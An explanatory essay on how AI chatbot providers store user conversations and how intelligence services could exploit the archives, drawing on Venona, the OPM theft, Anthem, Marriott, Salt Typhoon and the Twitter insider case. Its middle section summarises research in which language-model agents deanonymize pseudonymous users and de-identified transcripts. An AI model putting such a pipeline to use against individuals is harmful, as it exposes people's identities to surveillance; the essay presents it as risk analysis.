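# The long-term counterintelligence risk of AI providers keeping user conversations

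## How conversations are stored and why an intelligence service would want them

Companies that run AI chatbots (*providers*), such as OpenAI with ChatGPT, Anthropic with Claude and Google with Gemini, keep copies of users' *conversations*, which consist of the text a user sends (*prompts*) and the model's replies (*outputs*). The *retention period* is how long a provider keeps a conversation before its scheduled deletion, and it ranges from zero days to several years. *Counterintelligence* is the work of stopping foreign intelligence services from learning a state's or an organisation's secrets or recruiting its people. Stored conversations matter to counterintelligence because people tell chatbots about their jobs and private lives, and a thief can take the record long after the user has forgotten it.

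In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advises on computer security, published *ChatGPT and large language models*, by two of its technical directors, David C and Paul J. The paper warned that the provider could see and store every query, although chatbots of that time did not absorb one person's question and repeat it to the next, as many people feared. The provider would almost certainly use the stored queries for development at some point, so its partners and contractors might read them too. Attackers might hack the store or, more likely in the directors' view, the company might expose it by accident. A firm with a different attitude to privacy might buy the provider and get the archive along with it. The directors also warned about what someone could learn by reading many queries from the same login together.

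Later that year, *Chatbot Honeypot*, an opinion essay in Scientific American, applied the argument to people with security clearances. It warned that an officer who may not discuss work at home could be drawn to a companion app such as Replika, which simulates friendship or romance, and become an "unwitting leaker". The essay reported no case of a foreign service exploiting this risk.

Officials have since spoken more bluntly about AI providers as targets. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission on China, described AI developers as relative upstarts with little experience of sophisticated espionage. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency stated that foreign intelligence services are "actively targeting" the AI labs' models, research and people (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*).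 The statement is good evidence that capable services are trying to get in, but weaker evidence that they are after the chat logs, because it did not mention users' conversations.

### The path of one prompt

Suppose a trade official pastes a draft negotiating position into a consumer chatbot (a service for individuals, rather than one that organisations buy under contract) and asks for a shorter version.

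The user's text travels to the provider's servers, where the model ordinarily has to process it in readable form. The servers may keep intermediate results to avoid repeating the computation. When other companies' software calls OpenAI's models through its API, OpenAI may keep these results, encrypted, for up to 24 hours on the machine that ran the request.

The conversation is also saved in the official's account history so they can return to it later. Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a regular chat stays there until the user deletes it, even if they archive it. A file uploaded with the prompt may be stored in a separate library and remain after the chat is deleted. Gemini deletes the history after 18 months unless the user chooses another period, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

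Another copy exists to catch misuse. Automated classifiers score conversations for signs of abuse, and the provider logs the results. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs for its API can contain the prompt, the response and the classifier's verdict, and last up to 30 days by default. Text that a classifier flags can live much longer: up to two years, with the scores kept for up to seven, under Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

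People read some of this material. OpenAI lets authorised employees and contractors open user content to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, handle legal matters, and improve its models unless the user has opted out. It logs each access. Google sends a subset of Gemini chats to reviewers, some of whom work for outside firms, after disconnecting the chats from the user's account. A reviewer who received the trade official's prompt would not see the account name but would see the negotiating position, and the ministry too if the draft mentions it.

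If the user's settings permit, the provider then adds the conversation to a training set, the text it uses to build later models. Providers usually de-identify these copies by removing names and other identifying details. Anthropic may keep such copies for up to five years. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and deleting the text afterwards does not change them. Text also remains in the backups that the provider keeps to recover from failures.

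Now suppose the official regrets the whole thing and presses delete. The chat disappears from the screen at once, and OpenAI and Anthropic both remove it from their main systems within 30 days. Several copies can escape:

- A file in the separate library needs its own deletion. OpenAI's backups may then hold it for up to another 30 days.
- OpenAI exempts chats that it has already de-identified and separated from the account. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have seen for up to three years, whatever the user deletes.
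- A legal hold, a duty to preserve data for litigation, overrides normal deletion. OpenAI began complying with one such order in its dispute with The New York Times while it was still challenging it.
- Anthropic leaves a deleted chat out of future training, but the chat remains in training runs already under way and in finished models.

Business customers can often arrange for providers to keep less data. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing the request. OpenAI offers ZDR only to customers it approves, and even under ZDR some API features, including stored conversations and uploaded files, keep data until the customer deletes it.

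Users would have trouble working out how their chats are handled. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of six US developers, found that all of them govern chat data through multiple documents beyond their main privacy policies, and that OpenAI relied on at least six documents.

### Four routes to the data

An intelligence service could reach these copies by intrusion, through an insider, by legal compulsion, or by extraction from a trained model.

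The data an intruder can steal depends on which system they breach. Account histories are the most valuable, because they link each conversation to a registered user and to everything else that user has asked. A training store may go back much further but lacks users' names. Either can yield a very large amount of data, and the amount stolen keeps growing until someone notices the breach.

An insider is better placed than an outsider to look up a particular person. An employee with access to account histories can find out what that person has been asking and copy a few pages, which is much harder to spot than a bulk export. OpenAI's access limits and logs address this risk, though a log only helps if somebody examines it. Contractors also have access to some conversations, because OpenAI sends portions of content to outside firms for annotation and safety work, and it stores content on its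 own and its service providers' systems around the world.

Legal compulsion yields complete records tied to named users, because the provider collects them. Malwarebytes' *Your AI chats could be used in court* (2026) reports a Washington Post count of 12 court cases in two years that cite chatbot logs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, argues that the authorities need a warrant to read these logs because the constitutional protection for letters and emails also covers them. Those are domestic disputes. A foreign service can use legal compulsion only where its own state's law reaches the provider, its staff or its servers, and the user's government may then never learn of the demand.

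An attacker with ordinary access to a model can sometimes extract text from its training data without breaking into the provider's systems. This is possible because models memorize some of that text, storing it in their parameters in a form they can reproduce. The attacker can recover only fragments of conversations that were used in training, and has little control over whose conversations they come from. Deleting the stored copies of those conversations does not remove the memorized text from the model.

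### What a service could do with conversations

An intelligence service could use stored conversations to identify people. From about 2013, US intelligence noticed that Chinese operatives were rapidly identifying undercover CIA officers who flew into African and European countries, sometimes as soon as they had cleared passport control, according to three former US officials in Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe*. US authorities believe that Chinese services match stolen personnel files against stolen records from health insurers and banks to find spies and officials with security clearances, according to To Vima's *China Is Stealing AI Secrets to Turbocharge Spying, U.S. Says*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report. Chat histories could be matched in the same way. Few people tell a chatbot that they work for an intelligence agency, but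 questions about a clearance interview, a posting abroad and a school near a particular base come close to revealing it.

An intelligence service could also use conversations to find pressure points. People ask chatbots about health, money, work and relationships, and according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*, the result may be a more intimate record than search engines or social networks usually get. Lohn told the commission that AI users now hold verbatim records of things they would once have told only a therapist or a spouse, in formats that are easy to steal and use for coercion. He was describing "memory palaces", open-source tools that record a person's every exchange with an AI so that the model can use them later, but a provider's account history is a very similar record. Conversations may also reveal things that the medical and financial files hackers have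 stolen in the past do not, such as that someone has hidden a debt from their family.

Conversations can also disclose plans. In the opinion piece *An Emerging Risk*, Johnson, a US Army strategist who teaches at the National Defense University, imagines a military college student asking for a 500-word essay on how China would respond to an exercise to resupply Second Thomas Shoal, a disputed reef in the South China Sea. The prompt shows an operational interest, and the follow-up prompts show which answers the student found unconvincing and what the student worries about. Johnson argues that such prompts from many officers form a "cognitive fingerprint" of American strategic thought.

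The claim about individual plans seems sound, but the claim about a whole military's thinking is harder to accept.

Johnson's point about individual plans is sound, but the point about a whole military's thinking is harder to accept, because many such prompts are coursework or idle hypotheticals that an analyst would have to tell apart from real planning. Johnson gives no example of a service having done this. Johnson also makes the useful observation that moving officers onto a protected government version of Gemini guards their prompts better but gathers them in one place.

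### Why bulk text is cheaper to search

The size of a stolen archive used to protect most of the people in it. Chinese hackers had probably collected more personal data than human analysts could sift, according to the report in To Vima, but AI does not have that limit. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the newspaper that the company had seen evidence of AI combining stolen data sets to choose targets. He cited very specific targeting in a 2021 attack on Microsoft's email servers, which suggests this but does not show how the attackers chose their targets.

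*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with a pipeline that finds the person behind a pseudonymous account. A language model condenses the account's posts into a profile of job, places, interests and small disclosures. Software converts each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to those of similar texts, and picks the nearest candidates from a pool of thousands or millions. A stronger model then reasons over the shortlist, so the compute-heavy step covers only a few candidates. A final step attaches a confidence score so that the attacker can discard weak matches.

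In a separate test, the team gave web-searching agents the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. The agents correctly named 226 of them (67%), and about nine in ten of their guesses were right. Each profile cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might need hours. At that price, an intelligence service could work through 10,000 people for $10,000 to $40,000. These users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so they were easier to find than people who try to stay hidden, even though the researchers removed the links for the test.

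The same techniques weaken de-identification. Anthropic has published redacted transcripts of interviews about how people use AI. Lermen and colleagues' agent correctly identified 9 of the 33 scientists in them who had discussed past research, according to the researchers' own manual check. In *AgentDoxx* (2026), a small model's first pass over all 1,250 transcripts produced a high-confidence candidate for 124 of them (9.9%), before repeated runs to remove false matches. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), Ko, Jeong and colleagues gave an agent 40 search histories from the logs that AOL released in 2006, and it named 10 people whose identities the researchers could corroborate. The researchers had chosen histories rich in local and professional detail, so the one-in-four rate is not an estimate for ordinary users.

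A thief who held both named and de-identified conversations could match them without searching the web. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether a provider could match anonymous prompts to users whose earlier chats it held. Their method looked for the known conversation with the closest embedding. It linked at least one conversation for 50–75% of people using coding assistants, and for up to about 10% of general chat users. Rewriting the prompts to remove personal details and quirks of style made almost no difference.

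The coding result is based on only about 30 users, and both results have a 10% false-match rate for people outside the known set, which would mean 100,000 wrong names among a million such people. The method is therefore far better suited to checking a short list of suspects than to searching everyone. It is still a strong reason for *segregation*, which means keeping classes of data in separate systems with separate access rights and keys, so that one break-in does not expose both sets of data needed for a match.

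### How much an intruder gets

The number of conversations an intruder can steal depends partly on how long the provider keeps them. If a provider receives N conversations a day and keeps each for R days, it holds N × R conversations when the intruder arrives. If the intruder stays for D days (the *dwell time*, from entry to removal) and copies new conversations as they come in, each day adds another N, for a total of about N(R + D).

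| Dwell time | 30-day retention | Five-year retention (1,826 days) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off copy | 30 N | 1,826 N | 61 |
| 30 days | 60 N | 1,856 N | 31 |
| One year | 395 N | 2,191 N | 5.5 |

Short retention therefore helps most against a thief who gets in once and leaves. If an intruder stays for a year, most of the loss under a 30-day rule happens during the stay, so detecting the intruder quickly matters more than deleting conversations quickly. Even with zero retention, an intruder who can read live traffic still gets N × D, but this requires access inside the processing systems, whereas stored conversations can be stolen by copying a database.

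The formula assumes steady traffic, but chatbot use has grown. If traffic doubles every year, most of a five-year archive is recent, and the ratio for a one-off copy falls from 61 to about 17. For an intruder who keeps access for a year, it falls below 2. The formula also assumes that every conversation is stored for the same length of time. If traffic is steady but only half of it comes from users who allow five-year storage, and the rest is deleted after 30 days, a one-off copy is about 31 times larger than under a uniform 30-day rule, and the older conversations in it lack names.

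### How long a secret stays sensitive

Counting every stolen conversation overstates the loss when some of the secrets in them are no longer useful. Suppose a provider stores N conversations a day and keeps each for R days, and a secret stays useful to a thief for S days. A thief who copies the stored conversations once then gets about N × R useful ones if R is shorter than S, and about N × S if R is longer.

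If a password's owner changes it every 90 days, a thief can get 90 days of live passwords under five-year retention and 30 days under 30-day retention, so the longer period exposes three times as much. If the trade official's negotiating position matters for the six months until the talks close, the longer period exposes about six times as much. For a secret that stays useful for more than five years, it exposes 61 times as much.

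Identities are the clearest example of such a secret. After hackers took US federal personnel records, officials feared that exposed intelligence officers could never be posted abroad again, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *U.S. officials worry hacked data exposes spies posted in China*. The hackers also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *5.6 million fingerprints stolen in OPM hack*, and fingerprints can't be replaced. Much of what people confide to chatbots is the same kind of secret, such as a diagnosis, an affair, a hidden debt, or a family member in a country whose government might threaten them.

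Encryption is also less reliable for secrets that stay sensitive for many years. Lotz reports that the National Security Agency has warned of adversaries who are preparing to decrypt protected information once technology allows. A thief could keep a stolen encrypted archive until its cipher can be broken. By then the passwords in it will probably be useless, but the identities will still be useful to an intelligence service.

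Some conversations become more valuable with age. Johnson's military student may hold a senior command in twenty years, and a graduate who asks a chatbot about depression today may later apply for a security clearance. Neither looks like a target when the provider stores the text. If someone steals the text, they will still have it after the provider deletes its own copy.

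## Espionage from stored records before chatbots: Venona, the OPM theft and Twitter's insiders

Intelligence services were keeping other people's messages and files for later use long before people used chatbots. The best-documented case is Venona, an American programme that decrypted Soviet telegrams from the 1940s and was still working on them in 1980.

### Venona: telegrams kept until someone could read them

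On 1 February 1943 the US Army's Signal Intelligence Service, a forerunner of the National Security Agency (NSA), assigned a small team to decrypt Soviet diplomatic telegrams. It had collected them since 1939 but could not read them, according to Benson's *The Venona Story*, the NSA's own history of the programme.

Soviet clerks encrypted each telegram twice. They used a codebook to turn words and phrases into groups of digits, then added random digits from a one-time pad, a booklet that only the sender and receiver had copies of. They added each column without carrying, so 7 + 8 gives 5. If the digits are truly random and the clerks never reuse a page, no amount of computing can recover the message, because every message of the same length fits the encrypted text equally well.

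In early 1942 the Soviet plant that made the one-time pads printed some pages twice and bound the copies into pads for different users, probably because it could not keep up with wartime demand. Suppose one clerk encrypts the code group 4271 by adding the pad digits 8830 without carrying, which gives 2001. A second clerk, using a copy of the same page, encrypts 1905 as 9735. An eavesdropper who subtracts the second result from the first, without borrowing, gets 3376. Subtracting 1905 from 4271 the same way also gives 3376, so the subtraction has removed the pad digits.

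The analysts still had to work out two code groups from the difference between them. They could guess that one message contained a common group, such as the one used before a name spelled out letter by letter, and check whether that gave a plausible group in the other message. Each correct guess filled in more of the codebook and made the next one easier. Richard Hallock, an archaeologist serving in the Army, found the first duplicate pages in trade telegrams in October 1943. In December 1946 the linguist Meredith Gardner read a 1944 message that listed scientists working on the atomic bomb.

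The share of messages the analysts could read varied widely from year to year. They decrypted 1.8% of the NKVD (Soviet security service) cables from 1942, 15% of those from 1943, 49% from 1944 and 1.5% from 1945, according to doc.surf's *Venona project*. They also decrypted about half of one naval intelligence link's messages from 1943, but none from any other year. When the Army collected the telegrams, it could not have known that those from 1944 would be so much more useful than those from 1945. It kept them all, and its analysts eventually read about 2,200 of some hundreds of thousands of messages.

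The delay between a message and the identification of the agent in it was typically four to seven years:

| Agent | Date of messages | Identified | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judith Coplon, US Justice Department | 1944–45 | Late 1948 | Two convictions, but appeals kept her out of prison |
| Klaus Fuchs, physicist on the bomb project | 1944–45 | 1949 | Confessed in January 1950; 14-year sentence |
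| Theodore Hall, physicist at Los Alamos | 1944–45 | 1950 | Never charged |
| Donald Maclean, British diplomat | 1944–45 | Spring 1951 | Fled to Moscow in May 1951 |

A 1944 cable exposed Maclean. It mentioned that the agent, whom it called by a cover name, was travelling to New York, where his pregnant wife was staying with her mother, and he was the only diplomat under suspicion who fitted. Hall went free because the FBI's evidence against him came from the decrypted cables, which prosecutors could not use in court without revealing that the United States was reading them.

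The Soviet Union learned about Venona from its own agents. William Weisband, who worked among the American codebreakers as a linguist, reported the effort in the 1940s, and Kim Philby, a Soviet agent inside British intelligence, saw its results in Washington from 1949. Moscow could change its ciphers, but the U.S. Army still had the telegrams it had already collected.

The NSA closed the Venona programme on 1 October 1980, more than 35 years after most of the telegrams were sent. The first translations came out in July 1995 (Benson and Warner, *Venona*, 1996), and some 2,900 messages are now public. Many of the people in the cables are still unidentified. In their 1999 book on the programme, the historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr counted 349 people in the United States with covert ties to Soviet intelligence, and could name fewer than half of them.

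### Harvest now, decrypt later

Security officials call the modern version of this *harvest now, decrypt later*, in which an intelligence service records encrypted data and waits for a way to read it. US agencies warned in NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023) that attackers could do this in anticipation of quantum computers, and that the damage would be worst for information that has to stay secret for a long time. On 2 December 2026 the NSA stated that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agency gave no example of a service that had later decrypted such data. Venona remains the main public precedent, and its analysts benefited from a printing mistake rather than a better computer.

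The NSA issued its warning because AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries that weaken some encryption now in use. The government has not published the details, but the NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that the discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who infers from the advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Browsers and websites commonly use these curves to agree on the secret key for a connection, so his inference, if correct, would matter to anyone who has been recording chatbot traffic. However, the NSA's guidance tells operators of classified networks to remove several encryption methods without describing any of them as broken. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government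 encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) also reports that experts say there is no evidence of AI having cracked modern encryption.

More is known about two results on RSA, an older method, that Google DeepMind published on 6 November 2026. RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring, which means finding the two large prime numbers multiplied to make a public key. AI agents working with human cryptographers found weaknesses in RSA with 1024-bit keys, which are numbers of just over 300 digits.

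The first result concerns forging digital signatures, which computers use to check that a message or software update comes from the right sender. According to Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, the agents repeated a laboratory forgery using about 391 years of computing time on a single processor core, while an earlier team had needed 1,380. Forging signatures lets someone impersonate a server, but it does not help them read an old recording.

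The second result is relevant to recordings. Keys usually come in standard lengths, so an attacker can do one large calculation and reuse it to factor many 1024-bit keys. That shared calculation takes about as much computation as breaking a single key. DeepMind's new method cuts the average computation for each additional key about 30-fold compared with earlier bulk attacks, according to WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026). Antipov reports an estimate of 500,000 to a million core-years for factoring one such key directly. A thirtieth of that is 17,000 to 33,000 core-years, so an attacker with 300,000 cores, the most that DeepMind used in its forgery experiment, would need roughly three to six weeks for each extra key, and less if the saving comes on top of earlier bulk methods. Nobody has implemented the bulk method, and the 30-fold figure comes from a mathematical model.

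Many websites used to set up encrypted connections by having the visitor's browser choose a secret session key and send it encrypted with the site's long-term RSA key. Anyone who recorded years of such sessions and later factored that one RSA key could read them all. Newer connections use a fresh key exchange each time, a property called forward secrecy, so an attacker has to break every session separately. Websites had largely abandoned 1024-bit keys by 2014, so reading sessions in bulk this way threatens recordings from before then. Chatbots came later and don't use 1024-bit keys. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher used the company's model Claude to factor an 896-bit number in September 2026, but 2048-bit RSA keys remain infeasible to factor.

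A provider's stored archive is harder to attack in this way than its traffic. Companies generally encrypt stored data with AES, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt and is not affected by the results on RSA. A thief who copies the encrypted files cannot read them without also obtaining the key, which may be possible if the provider protected it with RSA or an elliptic curve. But in most large thefts of records, encryption made little difference because the intruders logged in as authorized users and the system decrypted the data for them.

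The methods replacing older encryption are also newer than cryptographers would like. The US government's post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, include methods based on mathematical structures called lattices. Days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice problems that its own models had found. The company said the attack has no practical consequences today but lowers long-term confidence in structured lattices. An executive order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2030 to move their most valuable systems to post-quantum key exchange. Until they do, an intelligence service that records their traffic has some chance of reading it.

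### The theft of US personnel files

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the US government's human-resources agency. In 2014 and 2015, when it also ran most of the background checks for federal security clearances, hackers stole the files from those checks. Staff of the House Oversight Committee reconstructed the theft in a 2016 report, *The OPM Data Breach*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2012 | Earliest known access by an intruder to OPM's network |
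| 20 March 2014 | The government's computer emergency team warns OPM that data is leaving its network; OPM watches the intruder to learn more |
| 7 May 2014 | A second intruder logs in with credentials from KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background checks |
| 27 May 2014 | OPM expels the first intruder and misses the second |
| July–August 2014 | The second intruder copies the background-check files |
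| December 2014 | The intruder copies 4.2 million personnel records |
| March 2015 | The intruder copies fingerprint data |
| 15 April 2015 | OPM notices suspicious encrypted traffic to an outside address and finds the intrusion |

The second intruder had access for eleven months and began copying the most sensitive files about two months after arriving. OPM thought in May 2014 that it had dealt with the problem. The committee's staff argued that OPM could have prevented much of the theft if it had earlier required a physical card as well as a password to log in. In November 2014, OPM's inspector general reported that eleven of the agency's systems were running without valid security authorisation and advised it to consider shutting some of them down.

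Most of the harm from the OPM theft came from files that had been stored for years. OPM told people that if they had gone through a background check in 2000 or later, the thieves very probably had their data. Some older files were also at risk. The thieves' eleven months in the system added little to the exposure from about fifteen years of stored records.

The core of these files was Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a questionnaire of more than 120 pages for people who need a security clearance. Applicants list where they have lived, studied and worked, usually for the past ten years, and name people who knew them there. They also name their relatives and any close foreign contacts, and describe their foreign travel. The form asks about mental-health treatment, drug use, heavy drinking, arrests, debts and bankruptcy. Applicants must answer truthfully or risk prosecution, and the government keeps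 the answers to compare with those they give at the next check. Some of the stolen files also held notes from investigators' interviews.

The theft of OPM's background check files affected 21.5 million people. Of these, 19.7 million had applied for a background check, and the other 1.8 million were non-applicants, mostly spouses or partners of applicants. A separate theft of personnel records affected 4.2 million current and former employees. Because 3.6 million of them were also in the first group, the two thefts affected 22.1 million people in total. OPM first estimated that the hackers had taken the fingerprints of 1.1 million people, then raised the figure to 5.6 million in September 2015.

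The government offered the people in the background files three years of credit monitoring and identity-theft insurance. Congress raised this to ten years, then required the service to run until 30 September 2026, which has now passed. Credit monitoring warns people when someone opens a loan in their name, but it does not help an officer whom a foreign service recognises at an airport. The data can also stay sensitive long after the service ends, since someone who applied for a clearance at 25 in 2014 is now 37 and may have another thirty years of government work ahead.

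### Anthem, Marriott and the telephone carriers

Three other intrusions are often discussed alongside the OPM theft because US officials also attribute them to China. In February 2020, William Barr, then US attorney general, cited OPM, Marriott and Anthem as examples of China's "voracious appetite" for Americans' personal data. China has denied involvement in all of these thefts.

| Case | Entry | Discovery | Dwell time | Oldest records |
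|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPM | May 2014 (second intruder) | April 2015 | 11 months | 2000, and some earlier |
| Anthem | February 2014 | January 2015 | 11 months | 2004 |
| Marriott/Starwood | July 2014 | September 2018 | 4 years 1 month | No start date published |
| Salt Typhoon (telephone carriers) | At least 2021 for the wider campaign | 2024 | Over 3 years in one network | No start date published |

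Intruders broke into Anthem, one of the largest US health insurers, after an employee of a subsidiary opened a phishing email in February 2014. They reached a database of names, birth dates, social security numbers, addresses, employers and incomes, and took the records of nearly 79 million people. A database administrator discovered the theft in January 2015 when he noticed a query running under his account that he had not started. The database went back to 2004, so many of the victims were former customers, who were still exposed to the risk of theft but no longer benefited from Anthem keeping their records.

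Hackers entered the reservation system of the Starwood hotel group in July 2014. They were still there when Marriott bought Starwood in September 2016, and Marriott did not find them until September 2018. The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, put the number of affected guest records at 339 million. Marriott found that the hackers could have read more than five million passport numbers because Starwood had not encrypted them. British officials writing about chatbots in 2023 worried about careless buyers of an archive, but the Marriott case shows that an archive can also be compromised before it is sold.

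Hotel and insurance records reveal more when combined with the personnel files. A hotel record links a passport number to dates and places, and an insurance record gives an employer and a home address. An analyst who also has the personnel files can look for people whose travel does not fit their official job.

*Salt Typhoon* is Microsoft's name for a group of Chinese hackers who broke into US telephone companies, including AT&T and Verizon. In a joint advisory in August 2025, the US government and its allies dated the wider campaign to at least 2021, and the security firm Cisco Talos reported that the intruders had kept access to one network for more than three years. The hackers took call records (who called whom, when and from where) of more than a million people, many of them in the Washington area. US officials said the hackers obtained the calls or texts of fewer than 100. They also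 reached systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps, from which China could learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

The carriers held this data partly because the government required it. US rules make telephone companies keep records of long-distance calls for 18 months, and the wiretap systems exist because a 1994 law obliges carriers to make surveillance possible. When a state requires companies to keep records for its own investigations, another state's intelligence service can thus obtain them. Neither the carriers nor their customers could have avoided this by choosing a shorter retention period.

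Regular deletion would have done much more to limit the Anthem and OPM thefts than to limit Salt Typhoon. Much of Salt Typhoon's value came from being present while people made calls, so even nightly deletion would have done little against an intruder who stayed for three years. The Anthem and OPM thieves mostly wanted records that had accumulated before they broke in.

The dates in the table are partly guesswork. Investigators date a break-in from the earliest trace they find, but earlier traces may be missing because intruders deleted the logs or the company didn't keep them long enough, so the dwell times are minimums. There may be no start date for Marriott's records simply because the company never worked it out.

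### Twitter's insiders

Two Twitter employees helped the Saudi government find out who was criticising it on the platform. The account below follows the complaint that US prosecutors filed in San Francisco in November 2019 and the evidence at the trial of one of the employees.

Ahmad Abouammo managed partnerships with media figures in the Middle East at Twitter. His job included helping prominent Saudis with their accounts, and through it he came to know Bader al-Asaker in 2014. Al-Asaker was a close aide to Mohammed bin Salman, who became crown prince in 2017. In December 2014 al-Asaker met Abouammo in London and gave him a luxury watch, which Abouammo later offered for sale at $42,000. Shortly afterwards Abouammo began looking up the email address and telephone number behind @mujtahidd, an anonymous account with more than a million followers that published allegations about the royal family.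 Al-Asaker sent at least $300,000, some of it to a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's relative.

Ali Alzabarah was a Saudi engineer who kept Twitter's systems running. Ahmed Almutairi, a Saudi marketing executive who acted as go-between, arranged for him to meet al-Asaker in Washington in May 2015. Alzabarah began looking up accounts within about a week of his return. Between 21 May and 18 November 2015 he opened the data of more than 6,000 users, including at least 33 about whom the Saudi police had sent Twitter emergency requests. He could see email addresses, phone numbers, birth dates and IP addresses, which identify an internet connection and often show roughly where someone is. Prosecutors alleged that his job did not require this access.

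Notes that the FBI found in Alzabarah's email account suggest that he wanted a permanent position and help for his father in return. Money seems to have mattered to both men, but Alzabarah also had a family and a career in the country whose officials were making the requests. A provider's background checks are poorly suited to that kind of pressure.

Twitter's managers confronted Alzabarah on 2 December 2015, took his laptop and sent him home. He flew to Saudi Arabia with his family the next day and has not returned to face the charges. Almutairi is also out of reach of the US courts. Abouammo had left Twitter in May 2015. When FBI agents visited his Seattle home in 2018, he gave them an invoice he had just forged to explain the payments. A jury convicted him in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, money laundering, fraud and falsifying records, and a judge sentenced him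 to three and a half years in prison. An appeals court upheld the convictions in December 2024 but ordered a new sentence. The Supreme Court then agreed to consider whether prosecutors could bring the forged-invoice charge in California.

How the Saudi government used the data is less clear. Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, a Red Crescent aid worker, ran an anonymous account that mocked Saudi economic policy. Security forces arrested him in Riyadh in March 2018, and a court sentenced him to 20 years in 2021. His family sued because they believe the government learned his identity from the Twitter insiders, but nobody has proved the connection in court.

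The two employees opened a tiny fraction of the more than 300 million accounts Twitter then had. They needed neither malware nor much time, and Alzabarah searched for six months before anyone stopped him. A rule that blocked engineers from opening user data without a recorded reason would have helped, but a shorter retention period would have done little, because Twitter needs a current phone number or email address for each live account.

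### Evidence that stolen records exposed intelligence officers

The Saudi case is unusual in having a trial record. The claim that China used stolen data to identify American spies rests almost entirely on statements by anonymous officials.

In August 2015 Brian Bennett and W.J. Hennigan reported in the Los Angeles Times that foreign services were cross-checking stolen databases, including security clearance files, to identify US intelligence officers. Two US officials told them that the cross-checking had compromised at least one secret network of American engineers and scientists who gave technical help to undercover officers abroad. A month later the Washington Post reported that the CIA had withdrawn several officers from the US embassy in Beijing as a precaution.

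The reasoning behind the withdrawal shows how stolen records can expose people who are not in them. The CIA did its own background checks and did not keep its officers' files at OPM, while State Department diplomats had files there. An analyst could compare a list of embassy staff with the stolen files and suspect anyone who claimed to be a diplomat but had no file. Removing a few sensitive people from a database therefore does not protect them if everyone around them stays in it, and the same would apply to chat logs if only intelligence officers stopped using a popular service.

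The identifications of CIA officers that former officials described to Foreign Policy began in about 2013, before the OPM and Anthem thefts. The hackers copied OPM's background files in July and August 2014 and Anthem's records the following winter. The first identifications must therefore have come from something else, perhaps earlier thefts, travel and border records, or a human source. The OPM and Anthem records could have made an existing method work better.

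When an officer's cover fails, the agency may also be unable to tell which of several leaks was responsible. Between 2010 and 2012, China killed or imprisoned many of the CIA's informants there. Investigators suspected both a flaw in the agency's system for communicating with them and Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer who later pleaded guilty to conspiring to spy for China.

Officials have said little in public about the OPM theft. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect in June 2015. The government has never published an assessment of the damage, and it has good reason not to, since an assessment would show China which of its deductions were right. China's official news agency said in December 2015 that the theft was a criminal matter and that Chinese police had made arrests. The 2019 US indictment over the Anthem breach charged a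 Chinese man but did not accuse the Chinese government.

The anonymous accounts deserve some weight because several officials told different newspapers similar stories over five years, and the CIA apparently acted on the risk in Beijing. But former officials have reason to stress how serious a breach was, and they may have heard the same internal theory from one another. It seems almost certain that intelligence services wanted these records. They probably matched them against travel data, but the number of officers this exposed is unknown.

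### The case that most stolen data goes stale

Sceptics can point out that, more than a decade after the OPM theft, no one has been publicly named as having been recruited or blackmailed by a foreign service using the stolen data. Clapper told Congress in September 2015 that he had seen no evidence yet of anyone using the data. The files have not turned up for sale on criminal markets either. In June 2018 federal prosecutors in Virginia linked the personal details of loan fraud victims to the OPM theft, but then withdrew the link.

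The information in the records also goes out of date. Addresses and phone numbers change, people pay off debts, and troubled marriages recover or end. Many of the people who filled in an SF-86 in 2000 have retired. Information is also less useful for blackmail once the government has it, since an applicant who has told investigators about drug use has less to fear from exposure than one who hid it. That protection does not extend to what people confide only to a chatbot.

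The volume of stolen records also limits their use. An intelligence service that steals tens of millions of files can study only a few of them, and a service interested in someone in particular usually has quicker ways to learn about that person. Saudi Arabia got more demonstrable use from two men with access to Twitter's database than anyone is known to have got from the OPM records on 22 million people. The same was true of Venona, where the Army's analysts read about one message in a hundred or fewer, and much of what they read dealt with matters that no longer concerned anyone.

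The absence of OPM's files from criminal markets is at least as consistent with theft by a government as with the files sitting unused, because criminals sell what they steal. The lack of public cases is weak evidence in either direction, because a service that uses stolen files skilfully leaves nothing for the victim to find. Soviet agents in the 1940s had no public sign that anyone was reading their old cables until the arrests started, and the translations stayed secret for decades after that. The argument that there are too many records to read through has lost much of its force since language models made text easy to search.

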